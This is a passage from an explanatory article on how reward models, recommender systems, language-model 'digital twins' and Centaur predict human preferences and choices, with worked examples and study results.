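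loss = −ln [ exp(r_chosen) / (exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected)) ]

The fraction in brackets is the probability the Bradley-Terry model gives to the person's choice. Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.2 and the other 0.2, which implies a 73 percent chance that a person prefers the first. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second, and training changes the scores more in the second case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself, because here too only the difference between scores matters.

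Because the reward model computes its score from the text, it can also score answers that nobody has compared. Developers can have a chatbot write several answers and show the user the one with the highest score. They can also use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model mistakenly gives some kinds of answers high scores, the chatbot learns to produce those too.

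A recommender represents each viewer with a separate vector, whereas a standard reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who asked for it. That score combines the preferences of many raters, some of whom were tired, misread the instructions or disagreed with the others about what makes a good answer.

*DualEval* (2026) measured how often two reward models, one proprietary and one public, picked the answer a real user preferred, leaving out ties.

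| Questions | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 74% | 57% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 88% | 71% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 72% | 66% |
| General | 376 | 74% | 60% |

Guessing between two options would be right half the time, but even a perfect model could not reach 100 percent on matters of taste, because people disagree. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs, five raters compared each pair, and a single rater's choice matched the majority only 74 percent of the time.

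A model can also reach high accuracy without any information about the person beyond their question. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs answers that meet a particular user's wishes with answers written to ignore them. Given only the user's question, the best model chose the right answer up to 76 percent of the time, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between what individuals want and what people want in general. The unsuitable answers were also slightly worse overall, rated about 4.4 out of 5 for helpfulness against 4.9 for the suitable ones, which may have helped the model reject some of them.

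Zhou and Li tested whether reward models follow a preference that the question makes clear. They generated four answers in different styles and a question to suit each one. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery called for a different answer from a request for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models ranked the suitable answer higher in 70 percent of pairs, but ranked it first among all four only 49 percent of the time. Since language models wrote both the questions and the answers, the test measures how well reward models match an answer to a request, and gives little evidence of what actual users would choose.

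Accuracy on pairs is also a poor guide to how useful a reward model will be in training. *R-Align* (2026) examined reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. They picked the preferred answer 73 to 76 percent of the time, and within this narrow range their accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the chatbots trained with them. In this study, a measure designed to exclude correct choices based on faulty reasoning was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.95.

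### Allowing for the chooser's mistakes

The logit rule treats every departure from the best choice as random, but many human mistakes follow a pattern. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and wrongly infer that they value smoking.

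To avoid such errors, Evans and colleagues modelled the planner, meaning the process, with all its biases, that turns what a person wants into what that person does. Their planner can have false beliefs. It can also discount the future hyperbolically, so that something worth U after a delay of d counts as

U / (1 + kd)

where k is the strength of the discounting. With this formula, a person may plan to resist a temptation next week and give in when it is close.

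In one of their examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose k is 1, and a doughnut is worth 10 when she eats it and −6 one step later, when she regrets it. The café meal is worth 2 at first and 8 one step later. At the start, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five. The doughnut then counts as 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 and the café as 2/6 + 8/7 = 1.5, so Alice heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts as 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the café, two steps further on, as 2/3 + 8/4 = 2.7. She goes in, although without discounting the café is worth 10 and the doughnut only 4.

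Alice is naive in this model because she does not foresee her own change of mind. Beth has similar preferences but foresees that she would change her mind, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

An observer sees only the route Alice walked. The doughnut chain has another branch closer to where she started, so her route was not the best way to get either a doughnut or a café meal. The preferences inferred from it depend on how the observer assumes she plans.

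| Assumption about Alice | What her walk suggests |
|---|---|
| She has weak self-control and does not foresee it | She prefers the café, but not by a wide margin |
| She does not know that the nearer branch is open | She prefers doughnuts |
| She knows about both branches and has no trouble with temptation | She prefers the doughnuts at the further branch |
| She plans well but makes random slips | Very little, since the route suits neither goal |

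Beth's detour is just as ambiguous, because it also passes a noodle shop that is closed. If she thought the shop was open, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café.

Evans and colleagues' software used Bayes' rule to infer which combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases best explained the walks. In one test, the same person chose doughnuts on two walks and the café on a third, when she took Beth's detour. The software estimated a 59 percent probability that she preferred the café. A model without the discounting bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could explain the café trip only as a random slip, which also made its predictions of her future choices vaguer.

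The researchers then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew all the relevant facts and had gone to the café twice before. They rated temptation as the best explanation for Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best for Beth's. In the second, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference, and the software also rated these above temptation. In the third, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54 percent thought the walker preferred the café.

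The last result is close to the software's 59 percent, but the split was 27 people to 23, which could easily be chance. Still, it suggests that many people do more than count choices, since a simple count favours doughnuts by two to one. None of the experiments shows that the people or the software were right, because the walkers were fictional. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for further work.

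### Do people reason this way about each other?

Jern and colleagues had students rank choices between bags of sweets to test two accounts of how people infer a preference. In the first, people use a rough model of how others choose to work backwards from a choice to a preference, as in the liquorice example. In the second, they use no such model and simply associate visible features of a choice with a strong preference. For example, they might have noticed that people who turn down many options usually like the one they take.

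The researchers listed ten such features, including the number of sweets in the chosen bag, the number of bags turned down, and whether every bag contained the sweet in question. For each student, they looked for the smallest set of features whose weighted sum could reproduce the student's ranking as accurately as the inverted model did. Most students' rankings required at least four features. For 14 of the 41 students analysed, even all ten were not enough. The inverted model relied on only two assumptions, that people tend to choose what has more utility and that the utilities of sweets add up.

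In a second experiment, 42 students ranked the same choices, with electric shocks in place of sweets, by how well the imaginary chooser seemed to tolerate a shock to one part of the body. Choosing one shock over four reveals little, because nearly anyone would do the same. The students' rankings did differ considerably from those for sweets, but the inverted model fitted them less well. Its best version was off by an average of 4.3 places, compared with 2.3 for sweets.

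The students also differed more from one another. Jern and colleagues excluded three outliers and sorted the rest by how similar their rankings were. A version of the inverted model best fitted two groups with 20 students in total, and a pair of features better fitted two groups with nine in total. The remaining ten students did not belong to any group. Jern and colleagues concluded that association by features is psychologically implausible, but the experiment with sweets supports this much better than the one with shocks.

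## How well do machines predict a person's choices, compared with people who know them?

The students in Jern and colleagues' study judged imaginary people. With real people, researchers can check predictions against the person's actual answers and compare how accurate friends and machines are.

### Friends against a recommender

Friends should have an advantage over machines in predicting which jokes a person will find funny. Someone who has lived with Nadia for ten years, for example, has often heard her laugh and also understands the jokes. *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used jokes to compare people with machines for this reason.

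The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described one of the experiments in Valley News (2016). The researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors at a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives. Everyone rated the same 12 jokes without seeing their partner's screen. They then read their partner's ratings of four randomly chosen jokes and predicted how their partner had rated the other eight. A recommender system did the same task. It used ratings from 454 people to model how someone's ratings of any four jokes relate to their ratings of the rest.

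The partners predicted quite well, but the recommender was more accurate. Yeomans and colleagues ran several more comparisons with thousands of people, and the recommender beat strangers, friends and family every time.

According to Sunstein, the recommender used only ratings, but these included hundreds of other people's ratings of the same jokes, which the partners didn't have. If nearly everyone dislikes a joke, Nadia probably will too. The contest doesn't show how much of the recommender's lead came from knowing how people in general rated the jokes and how much came from the four clues about the person.

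General facts about the listener also help. *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques* gives the example of someone with 100 contacts, 60 of whom would laugh at a particular joke. Telling it to a random contact works 60 percent of the time, and using decades of psychological research to choose the listener raises this to about 76 percent. The best predictor was how readily a person had laughed at other jokes, which mattered more than whether the joke suited that particular listener. Similarly, a good part of film ratings depends on how generously a viewer rates films in general. The researchers also found it hard to measure a person's amusement at a single joke reliably, which limits how accurate any prediction can be.

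*Studying and Modeling the Connection between People's Preferences and Content Sharing* (2014) describes an experiment in which people predicted a stranger's film ratings from part of that stranger's profile. They were generally less accurate than collaborative filtering, and their accuracy fell as the profile became more like their own, perhaps because they were guessing what they themselves would like. But *Recommendation as Generalization* (Bourgin, Abbott and Griffiths, 2020) cites research in which strangers outperformed a recommender for people with unusual profiles. Few other people have records like theirs, so collaborative filtering has little data to base its predictions on.

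Machines can also beat a friend's predictions more easily than the person's own. According to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do.

Yeomans and colleagues found that people were reluctant to rely on the joke recommender even though it was the better predictor, partly because they believed human recommendations were easier to understand. A friend can explain a recommendation by saying that Nadia likes puns, while the recommender's choice is based only on a pattern of ratings.

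This reluctance is not universal. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to another person's, though less so when the alternative is their own estimate. *Do people like algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch) reports preliminary results in which people were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm when they knew nothing about either. Many of them moved towards the algorithm when given a brief account of the data behind it.

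### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model given detailed data on one person and asked to answer as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of people from an American panel that Toubia, Gui and colleagues had set up in *Database Report* (2025). Each member had spent nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and personal circumstances. To create a twin, the researchers put all of one person's answers into the model's prompt.

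They then invited the same people to join 19 new studies on subjects such as misinformation, privacy, hiring algorithms and luxury goods, and 1,784 took part in total. Each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart, and the researchers compared the two on 164 outcomes registered in advance.

They measured accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the person's answer and the twin's) / (range of the scale)

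If Nadia answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, they differ by 1 out of a possible 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748.

A near miss earns most of the credit for an exact answer, so this score does not mean that the twins gave the right answer three times out of four. On a seven-point scale, answering 4 to everything cannot score below 0.5, and would average 0.71 if all seven answers were equally common. Peng and colleagues therefore calculated what less informed predictions would score.

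| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (language model, same prompt for everyone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A language model with no information about a person predicted their choices almost as accurately as their twin did. The small difference in accuracy between twins and models given only demographic facts could easily be due to chance.

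People do not always repeat their own answers, which limits how accurately their answers can be predicted. When the panel's members answered some of the original questions a second time, they matched their earlier answers with an accuracy of 0.817. That figure comes from different questions, so it is only a rough ceiling for the new studies. Using that ceiling, the twins covered 63 percent of the distance between random answers and a person's own consistency, while the model that had no information about the person covered 56 percent.

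Most of these results come from GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall.

The weakness may lie partly in the personal data, since even 500 answers seem to contain only limited information about how someone will respond to something new. To investigate this, the researchers trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on the same 500 answers. Unlike the twins, XGBoost could also learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Even with 650 participants to learn from, its average correlation with people's answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well on this measure as XGBoost did with about 180 participants, which is impressive given that they had no answers to the new questions to learn from.

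### Getting an answer right and telling people apart

Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation in the table for each question. Unlike accuracy, it measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of answers rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that a twin's answer does not help predict whether the person answered high or low.

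The average correlation of 0.197 is low. If answers follow a bell curve and we use the twins of two randomly chosen people to guess which person gave the higher answer, we will be right about 56 percent of the time.

Accuracy can stay almost the same while correlation rises sharply. One of the 19 studies asked people how strongly they felt a lack of control. When the researchers replaced the demographic facts with the full set of answers, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

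Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people with similar demographics, here called Nadia and Omar. Nadia rates her lack of control at 2 out of 7, and Omar rates his at 4.

| | Nadia | Omar | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 2 | 4 | – |
| Prediction from demographics | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Prediction from full data | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Both methods are off by one point for each person, so they are equally accurate. But only the second shows that Omar feels less in control than Nadia.

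The right measure depends on the purpose. A charity that can afford to write to only half the people on its list needs to know who is more likely to give, so it doesn't matter if every prediction is a point too high. An AI agent that fills in a form for Nadia has to get her own answer right, and ranking her correctly relative to Omar doesn't help it do that.

### How the twins differ from people

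Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers. The first is that the twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from its human counterpart's, but only 0.175 away from the answer of a model without personal data.

Some of this closeness to the average is reasonable, because when little is known about someone, an answer near the middle keeps the likely error small. But it makes twins a poor substitute for a group of people, since strong views are rarer among the twins than among the people they model.

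The second distortion is stereotyping. The twins' answers were closest to those of models given only the demographic facts, differing by 0.132. Part of the larger gap between the twins and real people comes from human inconsistency, since a person's own answers on two occasions differ by about 0.18 on the panel's original questions. Still, a twin given 500 of a person's answers should differ more from a model given only that person's demographics.

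The twins' accuracy also varied between groups, which the researchers call representation bias. They were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and religious attendance.

The fourth distortion is ideological. Compared with the humans' answers, the twins' answers showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, more acceptance of hiring algorithms, and less concern that online targeting intrudes on privacy. Peng and colleagues think these attitudes probably come from the underlying language model.

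Finally, the twins' answers were too accurate and too rational. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, including ones their human counterparts got wrong. They also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which people become more likely to choose a product when a clearly worse version of it is added to the options.

In a new experiment, the twins did not show the usual human tendency to stay with a preselected option, although they showed it strongly in a famous older experiment. The researchers suspect that the model's training data included the older experiment's results. A correct prediction about a well-known experiment may therefore show only that the model was trained on text about it.

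### What 85 percent meant

An earlier study by Park and colleagues (2024) reported a much better figure for simulated people. Its simulations, based on two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, reached 85 percent accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure was normalised against the participants' own consistency. Participants retook the survey two weeks later, and the simulations were 85 percent as accurate at reproducing their first answers as the participants themselves were.

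*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a revised version based on the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, gives the underlying percentages. It also includes economic games, in which participants made choices with real money, such as how much to share with someone else.

| Prediction | Survey answers matched exactly | Average error in the games, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
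|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Simulation from interview and survey data | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives a normalised accuracy of 92 percent. But predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone would score 75 percent on the same scale, without distinguishing between any two people. The simulation closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, which is a more informative measure. Using interviews alone closes half of the gap, and using demographics closes about a twentieth.

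None of these figures can be compared with Peng and colleagues' 0.748, because Park and colleagues counted exact matches on most of the survey, while Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers.

The correlations are not comparable either. According to Peng and colleagues, the 2024 study calculated them across the questions each participant answered, rather than across the participants who answered each question. Suppose nearly everyone strongly agrees that honesty matters and strongly disagrees that queueing is fun. A simulation that gives these typical answers for everyone will correlate well with most participants' answers without capturing any differences between them. In the revised study, simulations based on demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with participants' scores on five personality traits, although their average error was no smaller than that from predicting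 the sample average for everyone.

A score therefore means little until we know how well a prediction would do without personal information, how consistently people repeat themselves, and whether the prediction can tell one person from another. Park and colleagues' simulations did well at distinguishing between people on survey answers. Simulations built from interview and survey data agreed with the actual person 73 percent of the time and with a simulation that had no personal information 64 percent. Simulations built from demographics agreed with the person 61 percent of the time and with the simulation that had no personal information 75 percent.

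Personal data thus improved predictions far more in Park and colleagues' study than in Peng and colleagues'. The newer model may explain part of the difference, but the questions probably matter too. Park and colleagues removed questions that the interview had duplicated, yet the interviews still contained the answers to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. Much of Peng and colleagues' material was new and less similar to anything the participants had already answered.

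The games are the part of the study closest to everyday choices, because participants' decisions affected how much they earned. In the games, two hours of interview and a long survey did not improve the predictions. Simulations given this information were no closer to people's choices than the average choice was, and they tended to choose the highest-paying option more often than people did.

Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' choices. Its error was lower, at 0.24, but it achieved this by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. They suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. As one remedy, they propose adding records of observed behaviour, such as everyday computer use.

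Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They collected the data and did the first analyses before founding it, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Centaur

A language model can also learn directly from people's choices in experiments. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, which contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, takes a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, then predicts the next one. Binz and colleagues found that it predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models, most of which cover a single kind of task.

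In one of these experiments, the two-step task, a participant first chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to a different second stage but occasionally leads to the other one, and a further choice there may earn a reward. Suppose Nadia's first choice takes her to the less likely stage, where she wins. If she repeats whatever preceded a reward, she will make the same first choice again, but if she plans ahead, she will switch, because the other option leads to that stage more often.

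*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports an average loss of 0.51 for Centaur on this task. This is the same kind of loss used to train reward models, and 0.51 corresponds to assigning a 60 percent probability to the person's actual choice, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. How close this is to the best possible prediction depends on how consistent people are in this task.

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play the task by itself many times. In some runs it played like a planner, in some like a person who repeats what was rewarded, and in others like a mix of the two, in proportions similar to those among human participants. This is better evidence that Centaur has picked up recognisable strategies than a low loss is. But a model can match the mix of strategies in a group without being able to identify which one Nadia uses.

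Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. As *Not Even Wrong* (2025) reconstructs their argument, most models in psychology cover one domain, but understanding the mind requires an integrated theory, so a model that can predict behaviour in any domain is an important step towards one. The critics reply that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, since it proposes no mechanism that might produce a person's choices. In their view, the same approach could fit data from any domain, including data that did not come from humans.

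Centaur's predictions are not at issue in this objection. Even without a mechanism, such a model can be useful to psychologists. If it predicts choices much better than their theory does, the theory must be missing some regularity in the data. But they would still have to find out what that regularity is and why people show it.

Peng and colleagues tried basing their digital twins on Centaur, but it did worse than GPT. They suggest the cause may have been the older Llama model Centaur is built on, the format of the questions, or the difference between these questions and the experiments Centaur was trained on.

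## When do patterns in past choices fail in new situations?

Suppose half the commuters in a town drive to work and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, fare and timetable. The logit choice rule predicts that a third of commuters will drive, a third will take the red bus and a third will take the blue one. Anyone who knows that commuters don't care about the colour of a bus will expect half to drive, as before, and a quarter to take each bus.

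The rule fails here for the same reason it failed with the second brand of green tea. Equal shares imply that driving and the red bus have equal utility. The blue bus is identical to the red one, so it has the same utility too, and the rule gives each of the three options a third. McFadden's derivation treats the unobserved part of each option's utility as an independent draw. But someone who drives because buses make her feel sick has the same reason to avoid both buses, so the draws for the two buses are not independent.

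The nested logit, one of McFadden's more general versions, puts similar options in a group. The chance that a commuter takes either bus is then

P(bus) = B / [B + exp(u_car)], where B = [exp(u_red/s) + exp(u_blue/s)]^s

The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how far the two buses count as separate options. If all the utilities are zero, B is 2^s. When s is 1, this is the ordinary logit rule, and two thirds of commuters take a bus. When s is 0.5, the share is 59 percent, and as s approaches 0, the share approaches the sensible answer, one half.

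Before the blue bus arrives, however, B equals exp(u_red) whatever the value of s, so every version of the model fits the old record equally well. More data of the same kind would not help to choose between them. An analyst has to find out some other way that colour is irrelevant, for example by studying a town that has already added a second bus or by asking commuters.

### The BART forecast

The BART railway was also a new form of public transport in a place that already had buses. The official forecast of 15 percent of work trips was loosely based on a gravity model, which divides a region into zones and makes the traffic between two zones proportional to their size and inversely proportional to the travel time. McFadden explains in Access Magazine that these models had no good way to predict the effect of a new railway, and that some "BART boosterism" also influenced the official forecast.

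His own team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, and interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975, when the trains were running. The print edition of Access Magazine (2002) gives the results for every way of getting to work.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | −0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | −2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | −1.2 |
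| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | +4.1 |

The forecast for BART was much more accurate than those for buses and driving alone. Fewer people took the bus than predicted, and more drove alone. We would expect errors in this direction if BART drew more of its passengers from buses, and fewer from cars, than the logit rule allows. But McFadden's team also overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, which could also have inflated the forecast for buses. We cannot tell from these totals how much each problem contributed.

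### A record of what was on offer

App users choose mostly from what the app shows them, and they are more likely to notice items near the top. Engineers call this position bias. Suppose 16 percent of users click on a thriller in the top row and 8 percent click on a documentary in the fifth. If 80 percent of users look at the top row and 20 percent look at the fifth, then 20 percent of those who saw the thriller clicked on it (16/80), compared with 40 percent for the documentary (8/20). A recommender trained on the raw clicks would leave the thriller at the top, where it would collect more clicks.

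Ratings can also be missing because people avoid what they expect to dislike. Nadia may have rated ten serious dramas and no horror films because she avoids horror. Models in the Netflix contest were trained and tested only on ratings that customers had given. Since people mostly watch what they expect to like, a model can predict these ratings well and still overestimate how much people would enjoy the films they haven't watched.

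A recommender can add to the problem by learning from choices that it influenced. Chang and Ugander (2021), in *To Recommend or Not?*, compared two ways a viewer might end up with a film. In one, she knows her own taste but has only a rough idea of what each film is like. In the other, a recommender has accurate data about the films but only a rough estimate of her taste. In both cases, moving every rough estimate partway towards the overall average reduces the average error. The penalty in matrix factorisation also moves estimates in this way.

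In an example with invented numbers, tastes and films are measured on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Nadia's taste is unusual, at 2. If the noise in each rough impression also has a standard deviation of 1, the best correction is to halve every impression. The recommender's impressions of Nadia average 2, so its corrected estimates average 1, and the films it suggests are only half as unusual as she would like. If she searches a very large catalogue herself, she halves her impressions of the films, so she picks one that looks like a 4. Films that look like a 4 are actually a 2 on average, which is what she wanted.

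Nadia's viewing record will therefore make her taste look more ordinary if she follows the recommendations than if she searches for films herself. If the recommender then treats the suggested films she watched as new evidence of her taste and halves its impression again, its next estimate will average 0.5. In practice the drift would be slower, because Nadia can ignore suggestions and the recommender still has her older ratings.

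Studies of real services have produced conflicting results on whether recommendations narrow what people watch and listen to. Chang and Ugander suggest this may be because researchers usually cannot observe what the same users would have chosen without recommendations.

### Correcting for exposure

If a service knows how likely it was to show each person an item, it can partly correct its record by giving more weight to people who were unlikely to see the item. This is called inverse-propensity weighting. The estimated share of all N users who would watch a film if the service showed it to everyone is

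estimate = (1/N) × Σ (y / p)

The sum runs over the people who were shown the film. For each person, y is 1 if they watched it and 0 if they didn't, and p is the probability that the service would show it to them.

Suppose an app has 500 comedy fans and 500 other users. It shows a new comedy to 80 percent of the fans and 10 percent of the others.

| | Number of users | Shown the film | Watched it | Weight (1/p) | Weighted total |
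|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy fans | 500 | 400 | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Other users | 500 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 205 | – | 300 |

In the raw record, 205 of 450 people watched the comedy, or 46 percent. The weighted estimate is 300 out of 1,000, or 30 percent, which is correct because half of the fans and a tenth of the others would watch the film if they came across it.

This works only if the probabilities are correct and all above zero. Getting them right is easy if the app picked viewers at random and recorded the odds, but much harder if users found the film themselves. If the app never shows the comedy to people over 70, we can't use weights to learn what they think of it.

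Finally, within each group, the people who were shown the film must be no more interested in it than the people who were not. Suppose the 50 other users were shown the comedy because they had searched for its star, and 20 of them watched it. The estimate would rise to 45 percent, although most of the remaining 450 have no interest in the film.

Large weights also make the estimate unstable. Each viewer among the other users counts as ten people, so adding or removing one viewer changes the result by one percentage point. If the app had shown the film to only 1 percent of this group, one viewer would change it by ten points. Analysts often cap the weights to prevent this, which brings back some of the original bias.

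### Recommendations that change beliefs

Recommending a film makes people more likely to notice it and also suggests that it is good. The correction for position bias assumed that a film's place on the screen affects only whether people notice it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated the two effects in a field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not stream them.

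For each user, the researchers took the 750 films that the site would have been most likely to recommend and randomly divided them into three groups with similar predicted ratings. The site could recommend films from the first group. Users also received surveys about films they had not seen from the first and second groups, which asked how good they expected each film to be and how sure they were. The surveys therefore reminded users of films in the second group without telling them that the site expected them to like those films. Films in the third group were neither recommended nor included in the surveys. The experiment followed more than 1,000 users for six months.

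| Group of films | Recommended | In the surveys | Share watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | No | Yes | 1.4% |
| Recommendation | Yes | Yes | 3.0% |

Recommending a film more than doubled the chance that a user watched it, while reminding them of it made little difference. This may be partly because a recommendation is more prominent than a survey question. But the surveys also suggest that recommendations inform people. Users were more likely to watch films that they expected to be good and felt sure about. When they had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectation towards the site's predicted rating. It also raised the chance that they opened the film's information page from 1.2 to 5.7 percent, while a reminder alone did not.

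A recommendation can change what someone watches by changing a belief about the film, just as news of the caffeine would change Nadia's order, whether or not it also changes what the person wants. This complicates any test of the recommender. If the site predicts that Nadia will love a film and shows her the prediction, she becomes more likely to watch it, so the prediction looks better than if she hadn't seen it. A model trained on her viewing record may predict badly when the site stops recommending the film or shows a different rating.

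### New people and new options

How well a model transfers to a new setting depends partly on how that setting differs from the old one. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, using data on lottery choices by 44 groups of people from 14 earlier papers. Participants had stated the guaranteed amount of money they considered as good as a given lottery, such as an even chance of $10 or nothing.

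The researchers compared two economic theories with two flexible machine-learning methods. Expected utility theory values a lottery by adding up the utility of each prize multiplied by the prize's probability. Cumulative prospect theory also allows for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. One flexible method was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and has no built-in theory of how people value lotteries.

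When the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same group of people, both flexible methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The margins were small. Prospect theory's error averaged only 1.06 times the random forest's. They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another, dividing its error by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted directly to the new group. In the middle 90 percent of cases, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The forest often transferred well, but its worst results were much worse than prospect theory's.

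The forest's large failures came mainly from new lotteries, rather than from learning the quirks of one group of people and applying them to another. Thirty of the groups came from a study across 30 countries that used almost exactly the same lotteries everywhere. Among these groups, the theories and the flexible methods had nearly identical transfer errors.

Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a simple example, in which each method has seen only one lottery and one answer.

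| Lottery | People's answer | Expected utility | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $10 or nothing (training) | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| Same lottery, different people | $4 | $3 | $3 |
| 10 percent chance of $20, otherwise $10 | $11 | Just under $11 | $3 |

The two methods do equally well on the training lottery and equally badly on different people. On the new lottery, the tree predicts that people would accept $3 instead of at least $10, because it learned only the answer to the training lottery. The theory used that answer to estimate how quickly extra money loses its appeal, and this estimate can be applied to any prizes. When the footbridge closes, a model of Nadia's dislike of main roads has the same advantage over a record of her turns.

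More varied training data reduced the problem. The forest did worst when every lottery in its training data had the same pair of prizes, and the gap between the methods narrowed when the researchers trained them on three groups instead of one.

### Flexible models with broader experience

Centaur is far more flexible than a random forest, but it learned from 160 psychological experiments instead of one. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested it on experiments they had left out of its training. The table shows the typical probability each model gave to a participant's actual choice, calculated from the paper's losses.

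| What was new | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two-step task, with flying carpets instead of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Questions testing logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

Here the flexible model transferred better than the specialised theories. With three options, the psychological model was only slightly better than random guessing, which would give 33 percent. Centaur's training data included the two-step task with spaceships and similar tasks with two options or more than three, so replacing the spaceships with carpets and adding a third option were fairly small changes. The training data contained no studies of logical reasoning. Centaur still improved on Llama in that area, but the researchers had no psychological model to compare it with.

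Other tests suggest that Centaur does worse on less familiar tasks. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants must work out a rule for sorting cards, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur had no training on this test. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur did the task itself, it kept following an old rule much more often than people do. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) successfully used Centaur to develop a theory about choices between options with several features, a task close to its training data. The researchers still expect Centaur to become less useful as tasks differ more from that data, and recommend studying human participants when the difference is large.

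These experiments concern people in general, but an AI agent would also need to apply what it has learned about one person to new situations. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 601 people each complete up to six of 12 tasks, which covered learning from rewards, risk and delay, categories and estimates, and sharing money. They trained a smaller version of Centaur to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another, then tested it on new people.

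To check whether the model used the personal information, the researchers sometimes replaced it with a different participant's choices. For tasks about risk and delay, this raised the loss from 0.79 to 0.86, which roughly means that the probability the model gave to the person's actual response fell from 45 to 42 percent. For tasks about categories and estimates, the loss rose only from 0.780 to 0.786. So a person's choices in one task do help predict their choices in another, but not by much.

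The researchers also left whole tasks out of the training. On these tasks, the model beat the version of Centaur without cross-task training in nine of 12 cases, mostly by very small margins, and did worse in the other three. Choices in everyday life may have more or less in common with one another than choices in these short online tasks do.

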